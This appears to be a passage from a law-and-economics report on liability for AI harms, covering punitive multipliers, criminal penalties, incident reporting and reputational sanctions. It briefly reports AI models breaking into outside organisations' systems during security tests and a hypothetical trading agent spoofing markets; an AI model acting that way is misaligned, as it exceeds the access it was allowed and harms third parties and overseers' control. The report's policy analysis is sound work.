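The standard remedy comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, modelled an offender who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A $1,000 fine that one offender in ten pays costs the average offender as much as a $100 fine that everyone pays. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, applied the same reasoning to accidents. If an injurer pays for only a fraction q of the accidents it causes, and each does harm L,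 the payment D must satisfy

qD = L, so D = L/q

The amount by which D exceeds L is the punitive damages.

### The multiplier in the clinic

Suppose again that the clinic chain and the nurse are careful and the developer is strictly liable. Testing costs the developer $20,000 a year and lowers the risk by four percentage points. If patients trace only a quarter of their injuries to the assistant, testing saves the developer only $10,000 in damages, so it stops testing. Raising the award to $4,000,000 brings the saving back to the full $40,000.

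| Share of injuries traced | Saving from testing with ordinary damages | Award needed to match the harm | Punitive damages per dollar of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $1 |
| 25% | $10,000 | $4,000,000 | $3 |
| 10% | $4,000 | $10,000,000 | $9 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $20,000,000 | $19 |

If patients trace a quarter of injuries, any award above $2,000,000 would lead the developer to test the model. An award of the full $4,000,000 would also make the developer pay, on average, for the $20,000 of yearly harm that remains after testing, so the assistant's price would reflect that harm.

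Under the Supreme Court's usual ceiling of nine dollars of punitive damages per dollar of compensation, punitive damages can fully make up for untraced harm as long as victims trace at least a tenth of the total. Under the three-to-one limit that state attorneys general want in the Tesla case, victims would have to trace at least a quarter.

When American courts set punitive damages, they focus on how badly the defendant behaved and seldom ask how often it escapes liability. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), two guests sued a Chicago motel that had rented them rooms it knew were infested with bedbugs. The jury awarded each guest $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Richard Posner upheld the award, partly because an injurer who is likely to escape liability needs a heavier penalty when caught.

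The $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla is harder to defend on this ground, since nobody can overlook a fatal car crash. But the cause of a crash can be hard to prove. The plaintiffs needed an outside expert to recover data that Tesla said it could not find, so Tesla probably pays for well under 100% of the crashes its software contributes to.

Courts would also have to estimate q, and they have little evidence for doing so with AI. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed. If these cases were typical, damages for such intrusions would have to be at least triple the harm, and more if victims who notice an intrusion often cannot tell whose model was responsible. But three cases are too few to set a national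 multiplier.

A court that underestimates q will set damages too high. If it thinks patients trace one injury in ten when they trace one in four, it will award $10,000,000. A developer that tests will then expect to pay $50,000 a year for $20,000 of harm, and may withdraw an assistant that is worth having.

### Tracing more of the harm

Lawmakers can raise q instead of the penalty. If better records let patients trace three-quarters of their injuries, ordinary damages of $1,000,000 would make testing worth $30,000 to the developer, and it would test without any punitive award.

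The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to report some incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. They would also have to keep forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (automatic logs of what a system does), according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

Becker's model implies the opposite approach. Investigations cost money, while a fine only transfers it, so the cheapest policy is to catch few offenders and fine each heavily. That policy fails if offenders cannot pay the fine, or if they give little weight to severe but unlikely penalties. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a review of the evidence, Nagin (2013) concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime far better than the severity of the punishment. Most of that evidence concerns street crime, and a company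 with a legal department may weigh its risks more carefully than a burglar does. Still, it is not obvious that the people inside a company who decide to skip a test take a 1% chance of disaster any more seriously.

### When the multiplied award is out of reach

A developer with $1,000,000 can pay for the harm it does to one patient but no more, so a $4,000,000 award has the same effect on it as a $1,000,000 award, and testing still saves it only $10,000. The larger award would make it test only if its assets exceeded $2,000,000. So untraced harm makes some firms judgment-proof that would otherwise have enough assets for liability to make them take care.

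Insurance helps less with punitive damages than with ordinary damages, because some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay them. The rule makes the wrongdoer bear the punishment, but it also leaves a poor firm without an insurer that might have insisted on tests.

In a 1985 article on criminal law, Shavell made an economic case for punishments other than money. He argued that society should use them when an injurer's assets are small compared with the harm, when the injurer is likely to escape punishment, and when the injurer gains a lot from the act. Besides sending people to prison, the state can take away a company's right to operate.

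Suppose a manager at the developer would receive a $2,000 bonus out of the $20,000 saved by skipping the tests. An untested model harms a patient in 6% of years, patients trace a quarter of those injuries to the model, and prosecutors win a conviction in a fifth of the traced cases. The manager's chance of conviction is therefore 0.3% a year, so a sentence will deter this manager only if it is worse than losing about $667,000. For most managers, a year in prison probably is worse than that, but losing a job may not be.

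### What criminal law costs

Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a patient suing in civil court only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The stricter standard protects innocent people but makes punishment less likely. If prosecutors can win only half the cases that patients could win, the penalty must double to have the same deterrent effect.

The US government also spends about $44,000 a year on each federal inmate and loses the tax and work the inmate would have contributed. The sentence itself does not compensate the injured patient, though a court may order the offender to pay restitution. Fines usually go to the state. For these reasons, Polinsky and Shavell would use monetary penalties to the fullest extent possible before turning to prison.

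For AI, the main drawback of criminal exposure is overcaution. The second reviewer in the clinic example costs $15,000 a year and prevents only $10,000 of harm. A manager who fears prison will hire the reviewer anyway, because the company pays for the manager's protection.

The same fear could reduce safety research. To find out whether a model can hack, developers switch off some safeguards and let it try. Cohen and colleagues think that doing this while the model is connected to outside networks could plausibly count as reckless. If prosecutors treat the missing safeguards as the crime, engineers will run fewer of these tests, but if they focus on the connection, engineers will have a reason to isolate the tests properly. A legislature could write that distinction into the offence so that engineers don't have to guess how prosecutors will see it.

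### Charging the company or the people inside it

Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. This is criminal vicarious liability. A company cannot go to prison, so a conviction mostly means a fine, which affects its incentives much as damages do. A conviction also brings stigma and perhaps the loss of government contracts.

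*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) examines what charging individuals adds. A company that can pay for the harm it causes already wants its staff to be careful and can discipline those who aren't, but the worst it can do is fire them. Only the state can threaten something worse, such as prison. Suppose an engineer earns a $20,000 bonus by faking a test report, has a 10% chance of being found out and would lose $100,000 by being fired. The expected loss is $10,000, less than the bonus, so the engineer cheats even though the company doesn't want it.

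Individual guilt is hard to prove when an AI agent causes the damage. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* presents a hypothetical trading agent that wrongly concludes spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. Spoofing means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them, and it carries up to ten years in prison. In this case no person knew about the spoofing, and at worst somebody was negligent in training or supervising the agent. Negligence is not enough for a conviction under the spoofing statute, and convicting people for the agent's acts would raise constitutional due process problems.

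American courts can jail food company executives without proof that they knew of a violation, on the reasoning that executives with the power to prevent violations have a duty to use it. In 2010, eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company, caused a salmonella outbreak. Health officials confirmed just under 2,000 illnesses and estimated that the true number was about 56,000. If only the confirmed victims could sue, damages would have to be nearly 30 times their losses to match the total harm. Austin DeCoster, who owned the company, and Peter DeCoster, who helped run it, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours that required no proof that they knew the eggs were contaminated. In 2015 a judge fined the company $6.8 million and sentenced each of them to three months in prison.

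This doctrine would suit an AI company's chief executive who can order tests and chooses not to. It fits engineers badly, because few of them have that power. But prosecutors do not always charge the most senior people first. They may charge whoever is easiest to convict, as Arizona did when it charged a test driver and not Uber over a fatal crash in 2018.

### Penalties that discourage a firm from looking

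A company that searches for its own violations prevents some of them, but it also creates evidence against itself. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that if a company is liable for every offence it uncovers, a higher penalty can make it search less.

Suppose the developer already tests its model and could also review the assistant's logs every year for $5,000. The review would catch some bad renewals early and lower the chance of harm from 2% to 1%. It would also leave a record of every remaining injury, so patients could trace all of these injuries instead of a quarter of them.

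| | No review | Review, full award | Review, lower award for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the review | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Yearly chance of harm | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of injuries traced | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Payment per traced injury | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer's expected cost | $20,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost to society | $20,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

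The review is worth doing, since it costs $5,000 and prevents $10,000 of harm. But with a $4,000,000 award, the review more than doubles the developer's costs, because the award is set on the assumption that three-quarters of injuries stay hidden, so the developer is better off skipping it.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) proposed keeping the penalty high but reducing it for companies that monitor their staff, report what they find and cooperate with investigators. In the last column, the developer pays only the actual loss when it reports an injury itself, so it runs the review and all the patients receive compensation. The discount does not weaken the developer's reason to test, because paying $1,000,000 for certain costs the same on average as a one-in-four chance of paying $4,000,000. Kaplow and Shavell proved this point for self-reporting in general in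 1994.

A developer would hide what it found if reporting earned no discount, but if reporting wiped out the whole debt, a developer that reviewed and reported everything would owe nothing and have no reason to test. The American guidelines for sentencing companies reduce fines by up to 95% for companies that have good compliance programmes, report and cooperate. Since 2025 the Justice Department's criminal division has promised not to prosecute companies that report promptly, cooperate and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Those companies must still give up their profits from the offence and compensate victims, which keeps what they pay close to the harm.

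Some evidence suggests that the approach works. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that American facilities that voluntarily disclosed environmental violations later complied better and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Part of this may be selection, since managers who disclose violations are probably more careful to begin with.

Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing its own test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Treating that review as a confession would discourage other companies from reviewing theirs. Cohen and colleagues advise firms to record every decision to reduce safeguards, with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, because a documented analysis can defend them against a charge of recklessness. That advice helps a careful firm, but if management approved a test that staff had warned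 against, the record would be the prosecution's best evidence, and the firm's lawyers may prefer that nobody write anything down.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the bill as already introduced, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported a day later that the senators planned to introduce it. The senators were responding to that summer's intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

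According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The bill covers whoever operates an agent, including firms, so it would apply to many deployers. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said executives could go to prison, and promised in the headline of a news release carried by Targeted News Service to make developers prioritise safety "or Face Prison Time".

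The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360. Existing law gives them little reason, because prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*), and nobody at the labs told the agents to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the reports on OpenAI's intrusions would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

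Cohen and colleagues think prosecution is possible under the present law, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread by itself across university and military computers. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI.

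The theory has a gap, because the damage need only be reckless but the access must be intentional. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, whereas a lab that believed its model could not leave a closed test environment had no such intention. This supports Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who told Johnson that the current statute was the wrong tool. The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju answers that after several such incidents a lab can no longer say it did not know. That would help to prove recklessness, but knowing that a model might escape is different from intending it to.

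The bill would close the gap by changing the required mental state. Its standard for developers, which covers what they "should have known", is in substance negligence. This has a clear advantage over a requirement of knowledge, which can reward a company for not finding out. The GUARD Act, another of Hawley's bills, would create crimes for companies that "knowingly" offer minors AI companions that produce sexual content, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. Under that bill, a company that never checked what its chatbot told teenagers would have a better defence than one that checked.

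It also relies heavily on a vague phrase. Any strong coding model can hack to some extent, so most leading developers will meet the knowledge test, and guilt will depend on whether their safeguards were "reasonable". Courts already find that hard to judge in civil cases, and a mistake here could send an engineer to prison rather than just cost a company money. The higher standard of proof in criminal cases would protect most defendants whose safeguards were debatable, but it would also mean few convictions.

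Developers of downloadable models would be the most exposed. As 葉 notes, users can remove the safety limits from such a model, so it is unclear what safeguard a jury would accept. Some extra exposure makes sense because harm from these models is harder to trace, but prosecution would be a crude way to decide whether anyone should publish them.

The civil half of the bill fits the theory better, but it needs careful drafting. The current hacking law lets victims sue only for compensation and court orders, not punitive damages, and it bars suits over negligently designed software. Unless the bill overrides that bar, victims may get nothing from the new duty on developers. Multiplying the damages for intrusions that companies did not report would also help.

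Criminal fines already contain a rough multiplier. Under general federal law, a court can fine a company up to twice the loss it caused. For a hack that did $1,000,000 of damage, compensation plus the maximum fine would come to $3,000,000. That is about right if victims detect one intrusion in three and prosecutors win every case, though they won't win them all.

Ohm sees a place for criminal law but also wants Congress to let consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and to make both strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths linked to one. These proposals fit the largest labs better, because those labs can pay for most intrusions and outsiders cannot easily judge their safeguards. Bailey doubts that even an amended hacking law would work, because Congress intends such laws to be technology-neutral. Most Republicans on Hawley's own subcommittee worried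 instead that new rules would let China catch up, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Some scholars would remove the requirement of criminal intent for certain offences. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that hire people through gig-work platforms to carry out parts of a crime without telling them its purpose. The agent cannot form criminal intent, the workers may not have it, and the user may have asked only for something legal. Krook would hold developers responsible through corporate governance duties and strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. If the penalty is a fine, such an offence resembles strict liability in tort with the state as the plaintiff, which is useful when there are many victims and each has lost too little to sue. Prison sentences, however, would punish even people who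 could have done nothing more to prevent the harm.

### Criminal investigations so far

Prosecutors have begun to test existing law. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's exchanges with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Florida law treats a person who helps commit a crime as if they had committed it.

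Krook describes a loose British precedent from 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a Replika chatbot had encouraged his plan. Under English law, a few approving words can make a human an accomplice. The judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime but did not examine the responsibility of the company that made it.

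Under the economic theory, the Florida case is a weak candidate for prosecution. The conversations survive in OpenAI's logs, so the link to ChatGPT is easy to trace, and the families can sue a company that can afford to compensate them. An accomplice must also intend to help, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know about the conversation.

The French investigation of X, the social network then owned by the AI company xAI, has a stronger rationale. Paris prosecutors opened it in July 2025 and later extended it to xAI's chatbot Grok, which had generated Holocaust denial and sexual images of real people without their consent. In February 2026 they searched X's Paris offices and summoned Elon Musk for questioning. Many people shown in sexual images like these never learn who made them, or lose too little money to justify a lawsuit, so civil damages would cover only a small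 part of the harm.

Most government pressure on AI companies is still civil or has not yet taken a definite form. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The article did not describe the inquiry as criminal.

### Fines for keeping quiet in California and New York

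California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reports. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amendments lowered these maximums from the $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

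These laws fine developers mainly for failing to disclose information and for breaking their commitments, not for the harm itself. If developers do report, the laws could still strengthen liability by giving victims and prosecutors a better chance of learning what happened.

Suppose a lab has had an incident that will cost it $100 million in damages if it comes out, and there is a 50% chance that it will come out even if the lab doesn't report it. Reporting costs $100 million. Hiding it costs, on average, $50 million plus half of any fine for not reporting. Hiding is therefore cheaper unless the fine is at least $100 million. A $1 million fine, which is less than 0.001% of the funds of a lab with $131 billion on hand, is enough only if the chance of discovery is above 99%.

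The fine for hiding an incident follows the same multiplier as the clinic's damages. If the chance of discovery is d and the liability is L, the smallest fine that makes reporting worthwhile is

F = L(1 − d)/d

The more likely harm is to be traced, the smaller the fine needed to deter it. SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, which probably raises that likelihood more than any inspection does. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, fines could reach $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. If that maximum applied to every day of concealment, the total would pass $100 million in less than a week. The EU's AI Act instead scales fines with company size, so developers of general-purpose models face up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

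Bad publicity makes reporting even more expensive. If news of the incident would cost the lab another $50 million in lost customers, the fine would have to be $150 million. California reduces this cost by exempting incident reports from its public records law. That makes a lab more likely to report, but the people its model harmed may not hear of the report.

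## Reputational sanctions

A lab that hides an incident is protecting its reputation as well as its money. Fear of bad publicity can also make a firm more careful before anything goes wrong, because customers and investors can leave without having to win a lawsuit.

Customers, investors, suppliers and staff leave a firm, or ask for better terms, when news of harm changes what they expect from it. A clinic that reads that the firm's AI system dangerously renewed a prescription expects more such errors, so it cancels its contract or demands a discount. Investors expect lower profits and pay less for the firm's shares, so raising money becomes more expensive. Suppliers may want payment in advance. Staff may resign, and their replacements may want higher pay. The firm's reputational loss is the present value of the future profit it loses in these ways.

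### What testing is worth when customers can leave

Suppose again that patients trace one injury in four to a strictly liable developer, so that ordinary damages of $1,000,000 make testing worth only half of what it costs. Now let R be the profit that the developer loses when a traced injury becomes public. Testing lowers the yearly chance of harm by 4 percentage points, so it saves

0.25 × 0.04 × ($1,000,000 + R)

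which equals the $20,000 cost of the tests when R is $1,000,000. If each clinic chain is worth $200,000 in future profit, five cancellations after an accident bring the developer to the break-even point, and a sixth makes testing pay.

Losing $1,000,000 in profit when customers leave has the same effect on a developer as paying $1,000,000 in punitive damages, but it usually costs society less because it adds no legal costs. If a clinic chain moves to an equally good supplier, that supplier gains the profit the developer loses, and the only waste is the trouble of switching. The injured patient, however, gets none of the money.

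The developer also can't lose more than it is worth. The calculation assumes that its assets and future profits come to at least $2,000,000. If the damages alone would bankrupt it, the threat of losing customers doesn't deter it further.

### Fraud and pollution

The best evidence of large reputational losses comes from accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 American enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. For the 384 firms with enough data, they added up the abnormal share price movements on days when news of the case came out. These firms lost 38% of their value on average, and $152.5 billion in total.

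Part of that fall corrects for the overstated assets, and would happen even if everyone still believed the firm's managers. If a firm overstates its assets by $10 and its shares trade at 1.5 times its assets, its value drops by $15 when the truth comes out. Karpoff, Lee and Martin used the firms' write-offs to estimate this correction at about a quarter of the total loss. They attributed about 9% to fines and class-action settlements, and the remaining two-thirds, $101.5 billion, to lost reputation. The reputational loss was about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

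This remainder includes everything the researchers did not measure separately, such as the time managers spent on the investigation and the cost of new controls, which a firm would bear even if no customer left. But many of the write-offs probably had ordinary business reasons, so the correction for them is likely too large, which makes the estimated reputational loss too small. The loss was also greater at firms that rely more on unwritten promises, such as good service after a sale, as we would expect if lost trust is the cause.

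Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% after a first allegation and 1.58% after formal charges. In the 148 cases with penalty data, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million. Firms with larger penalties lost more market value, so investors seem to have been reacting to the legal costs and little else.

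In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis and extended it to more recent cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant.

Accounting fraud damages a firm's reputation more than pollution does, mostly because of who is harmed. Fraud deceives investors and lenders, who then have to decide whether to keep dealing with the firm. Pollution hurts a factory's neighbours and gives customers little information about whether the factory's products work.

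Customers have more reason to leave a firm when its product harms them than when it harms strangers. A customer who gets $30 a month more in value from a product than it costs will stop buying it if they learn that it does them $40 a month of expected harm. If the same harm falls on strangers, the customer will stop only if they count each dollar of it as more than 75 cents of harm to themselves. Few people do, and those who do may think that one cancelled subscription won't change the firm's behaviour.

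Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* argues that legal and reputational penalties together should equal the social cost of the offence, so legal penalties must be larger where reputational losses are smaller. In the clinic example, the developer should lose $4,000,000 for each traced injury. If lost customers have already cost it $1,000,000, a court should reduce the punitive award, which is added to compensation, from $3,000,000 to $2,000,000. Without that deduction, a developer that tests would expect to lose $25,000 a year for $20,000 of harm. A court should not make the deduction when the victims are strangers and the customers have stayed.

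### Share prices after AI incidents

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. The theory predicts such a loss because service failures mostly hurt a company's own customers. But investors may also have expected lawsuits, so the fall in value does not by itself prove lost trust.

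Research on cyberattacks suggests caution about the size of the effect. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) estimates an average fall of 0.89%, which was no longer statistically significant after the standard errors were corrected. Ransomware had no significant effect. Data breaches and attacks on health firms did more damage, which should worry the clinic chain, a health firm that holds patients' records.

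Event studies may also understate the effect of AI incidents. They compare a company's shares with an industry index, but AI news about one company often moves other companies' shares, according to Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026). If an incident lowers one lab's shares by 5% and the AI index by 3%, the method counts only the difference of 2 percentage points, although the incident caused both falls.

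### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic went public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined them (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Nobel and Turing Award winners signed the statement (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026), and it had about 430 signatories by the following evening (Frank, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, 2026).

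The accusation resembles one of accounting fraud more than one of pollution. The signatories allege that Anthropic uses its safety branding "to court investors, employees, and the public". Anyone who chose the company for its safety record stands to lose if the record is worse than they thought, so the sanction should be stronger than it would be after news of harm to strangers.

So far there is little sign that the statement cost Anthropic much money. Ten days after it appeared, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that was losing allies in the safety movement. The shares might have sold for more without the statement, but an event study can't test this because they had no market price before it appeared. Some buyers may also have wanted a stake in the race that the signatories object to.

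Shareholders still stand to lose much more than any court could collect. If Anthropic lost 38% of its value, as the average fraudulent firm did, its shareholders would lose $380 billion. Two-thirds of that, about $250 billion, is nearly twice the $131 billion the company had on hand. A fall of 1.69%, the average for pollution, would cost them only $17 billion.

Staff can apply pressure too. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) reported the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI and who said both were more focused on beating competitors than on safety. Anthropic replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities. Researchers know more than customers do and are hard to replace. But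 those who resign over safety probably argued for it inside the company, so their leaving can both punish the firm and make it less careful.

No court has tested the signatories' claims, and some signatories have commercial interests. They include Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The signatories accept that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe lab. Such criticism could lead a lab to conclude that it is better to make no promises about safety.

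Grading every lab avoids that problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and moved Meta from sixth place to fourth. Customers who care about safety can use this ranking to compare labs that make promises with labs that don't. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also signed the statement, so Anthropic may question whether the grades are neutral.

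### Whether anyone hears of the harm

Reputational sanctions work only when people learn what a company has done. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases in which publicity seems to have changed conduct. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports, and AI companies reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them.

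One study found that AI companies rarely disclose incidents involving their systems. It collected 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 and compared 1,901 of them with the US securities filings that the companies involved made before and after each incident. The companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

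Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent, show that a company's filings can warn about one type of harm and omit another. In November 2024 its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings had already warned about the first type of harm but did not mention the second, before or afterwards.

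American companies must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. If a harm costs the company nothing, investors have no financial reason to care about it, and the company does not have to disclose it. Disclosure to investors is therefore most limited for the harms that carry the smallest reputational penalties.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report important AI incidents on Form 8-K, the notice they file after major events. They must already report important cyber incidents this way within four days. The proposal would make AI incidents public sooner, but its examples are systematic model failures, long outages and errors that companies must put right for many customers, so it would mainly help customers. A rule meant to protect third parties would have to define a reportable incident by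 the injury done to them.

General warnings about AI are common. In 2025, 72% of S&P 500 companies listed AI as an important risk (Vien, 2025, *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*), and 38% mentioned damage to their reputation, more than any other AI risk (National Law Review). Such warnings may soften the sanction. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk, perhaps because investors had lowered the price in advance. But when careful and careless companies publish much the same warning, a lower share price based on it gives neither a reason to improve.

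The news that damages a company's reputation often comes from courts and regulators. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of Facebook's face recognition, which Meta switched off in late 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Without the lawsuit, many customers would never have heard about the problem, so reputational sanctions are a poor substitute for liability.

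### Hidden harm and misplaced blame

Fear of reputational damage gives a firm a reason not to look for harm. Courts can reduce damages for firms that report their own harms, but they can't control how customers react. With the discount for self-reporting alone, an annual log review saved the developer $5,000 overall. If every injury that becomes public also causes a reputational loss of $1,000,000, that saving disappears. Without the review, the developer expects to lose $25,000 a year (2% × 25% × $5,000,000). With it, the developer spends $5,000 and expects to lose another $20,000 (1% × $2,000,000), for the same total.

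Confidential reporting, as in California, restores firms' incentive to investigate incidents. The EU's AI Act also requires firms to report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public. But customers then never learn which firms to avoid. For the clinic, a sensible compromise would be to tell the injured patients but keep the report out of the newspapers. The patients could then claim compensation, and the developer would still run the review.

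Blame can also spread to firms that did nothing wrong. Trout warns that an AI accident like Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. If such an accident cost each of five labs $10 billion in lost business, the lab that caused it would bear only a fifth of the industry's loss. It would have no reputational reason to take a precaution that cost more than a fifth of the industry's loss it prevented. Because careful labs would lose as much as careless ones, the labs would have a reason to watch each other.

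Customers may blame the deployer for the developer's mistake. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency, not the company that trained the model, loses its reputation because outsiders find it hard to tell who was at fault.

If the $1,000,000 reputational loss falls on the clinic chain and not on the developer, testing saves the chain and the developer $10,000 a year each. The developer will then test only if it can charge the chain the full $10,000 more for a tested model, and the chain won't pay that unless it can see the test results. Deployers also seem less prepared for the blame. Companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 58% of the incidents in which they supplied the AI system, but before only 24% of those in which they used someone else's. If incident reports named the underlying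 model as well as the product, other clinics could stop using the developer's models, which would give the developer its own reason to test.

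## When liability falls on the person with least power

Blame can also fall on the person at the controls rather than the developer or deployer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame when the system fails despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the people who designed it.

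### How blame reaches the operator

Operators are at the scene, and their mistakes are easy to describe. In March 1979, staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. The staff had made a mistake, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

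Official rules can place the blame on the person with least power. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and regulators treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has by definition not failed, so the fault must lie with the pilot.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after such a handover, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected its readings and the stall alarm stopped. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but the alarm started again whenever a pilot did so. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and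 had begun replacing them.

An approval step puts the operator's name on the system's decision. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers confirm each automated lane change by touching the turn signal, which would make the lane change look like the driver's own act. The clinic's nurse similarly approves 10,000 renewals a year. If a nurse's time costs $45 an hour, the $5,000 spent on review pays for 40 seconds per renewal. If the clinic chain allows only 10 seconds, the nurse cannot review the renewals properly but is still recorded as having approved them.

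Contracts add to the problem because a developer and a clinic chain can bargain over who pays for a failure, while a nurse usually has to accept the terms on offer. A software supplier can state in its contract, at no cost to itself, that the clinician is responsible for every decision.

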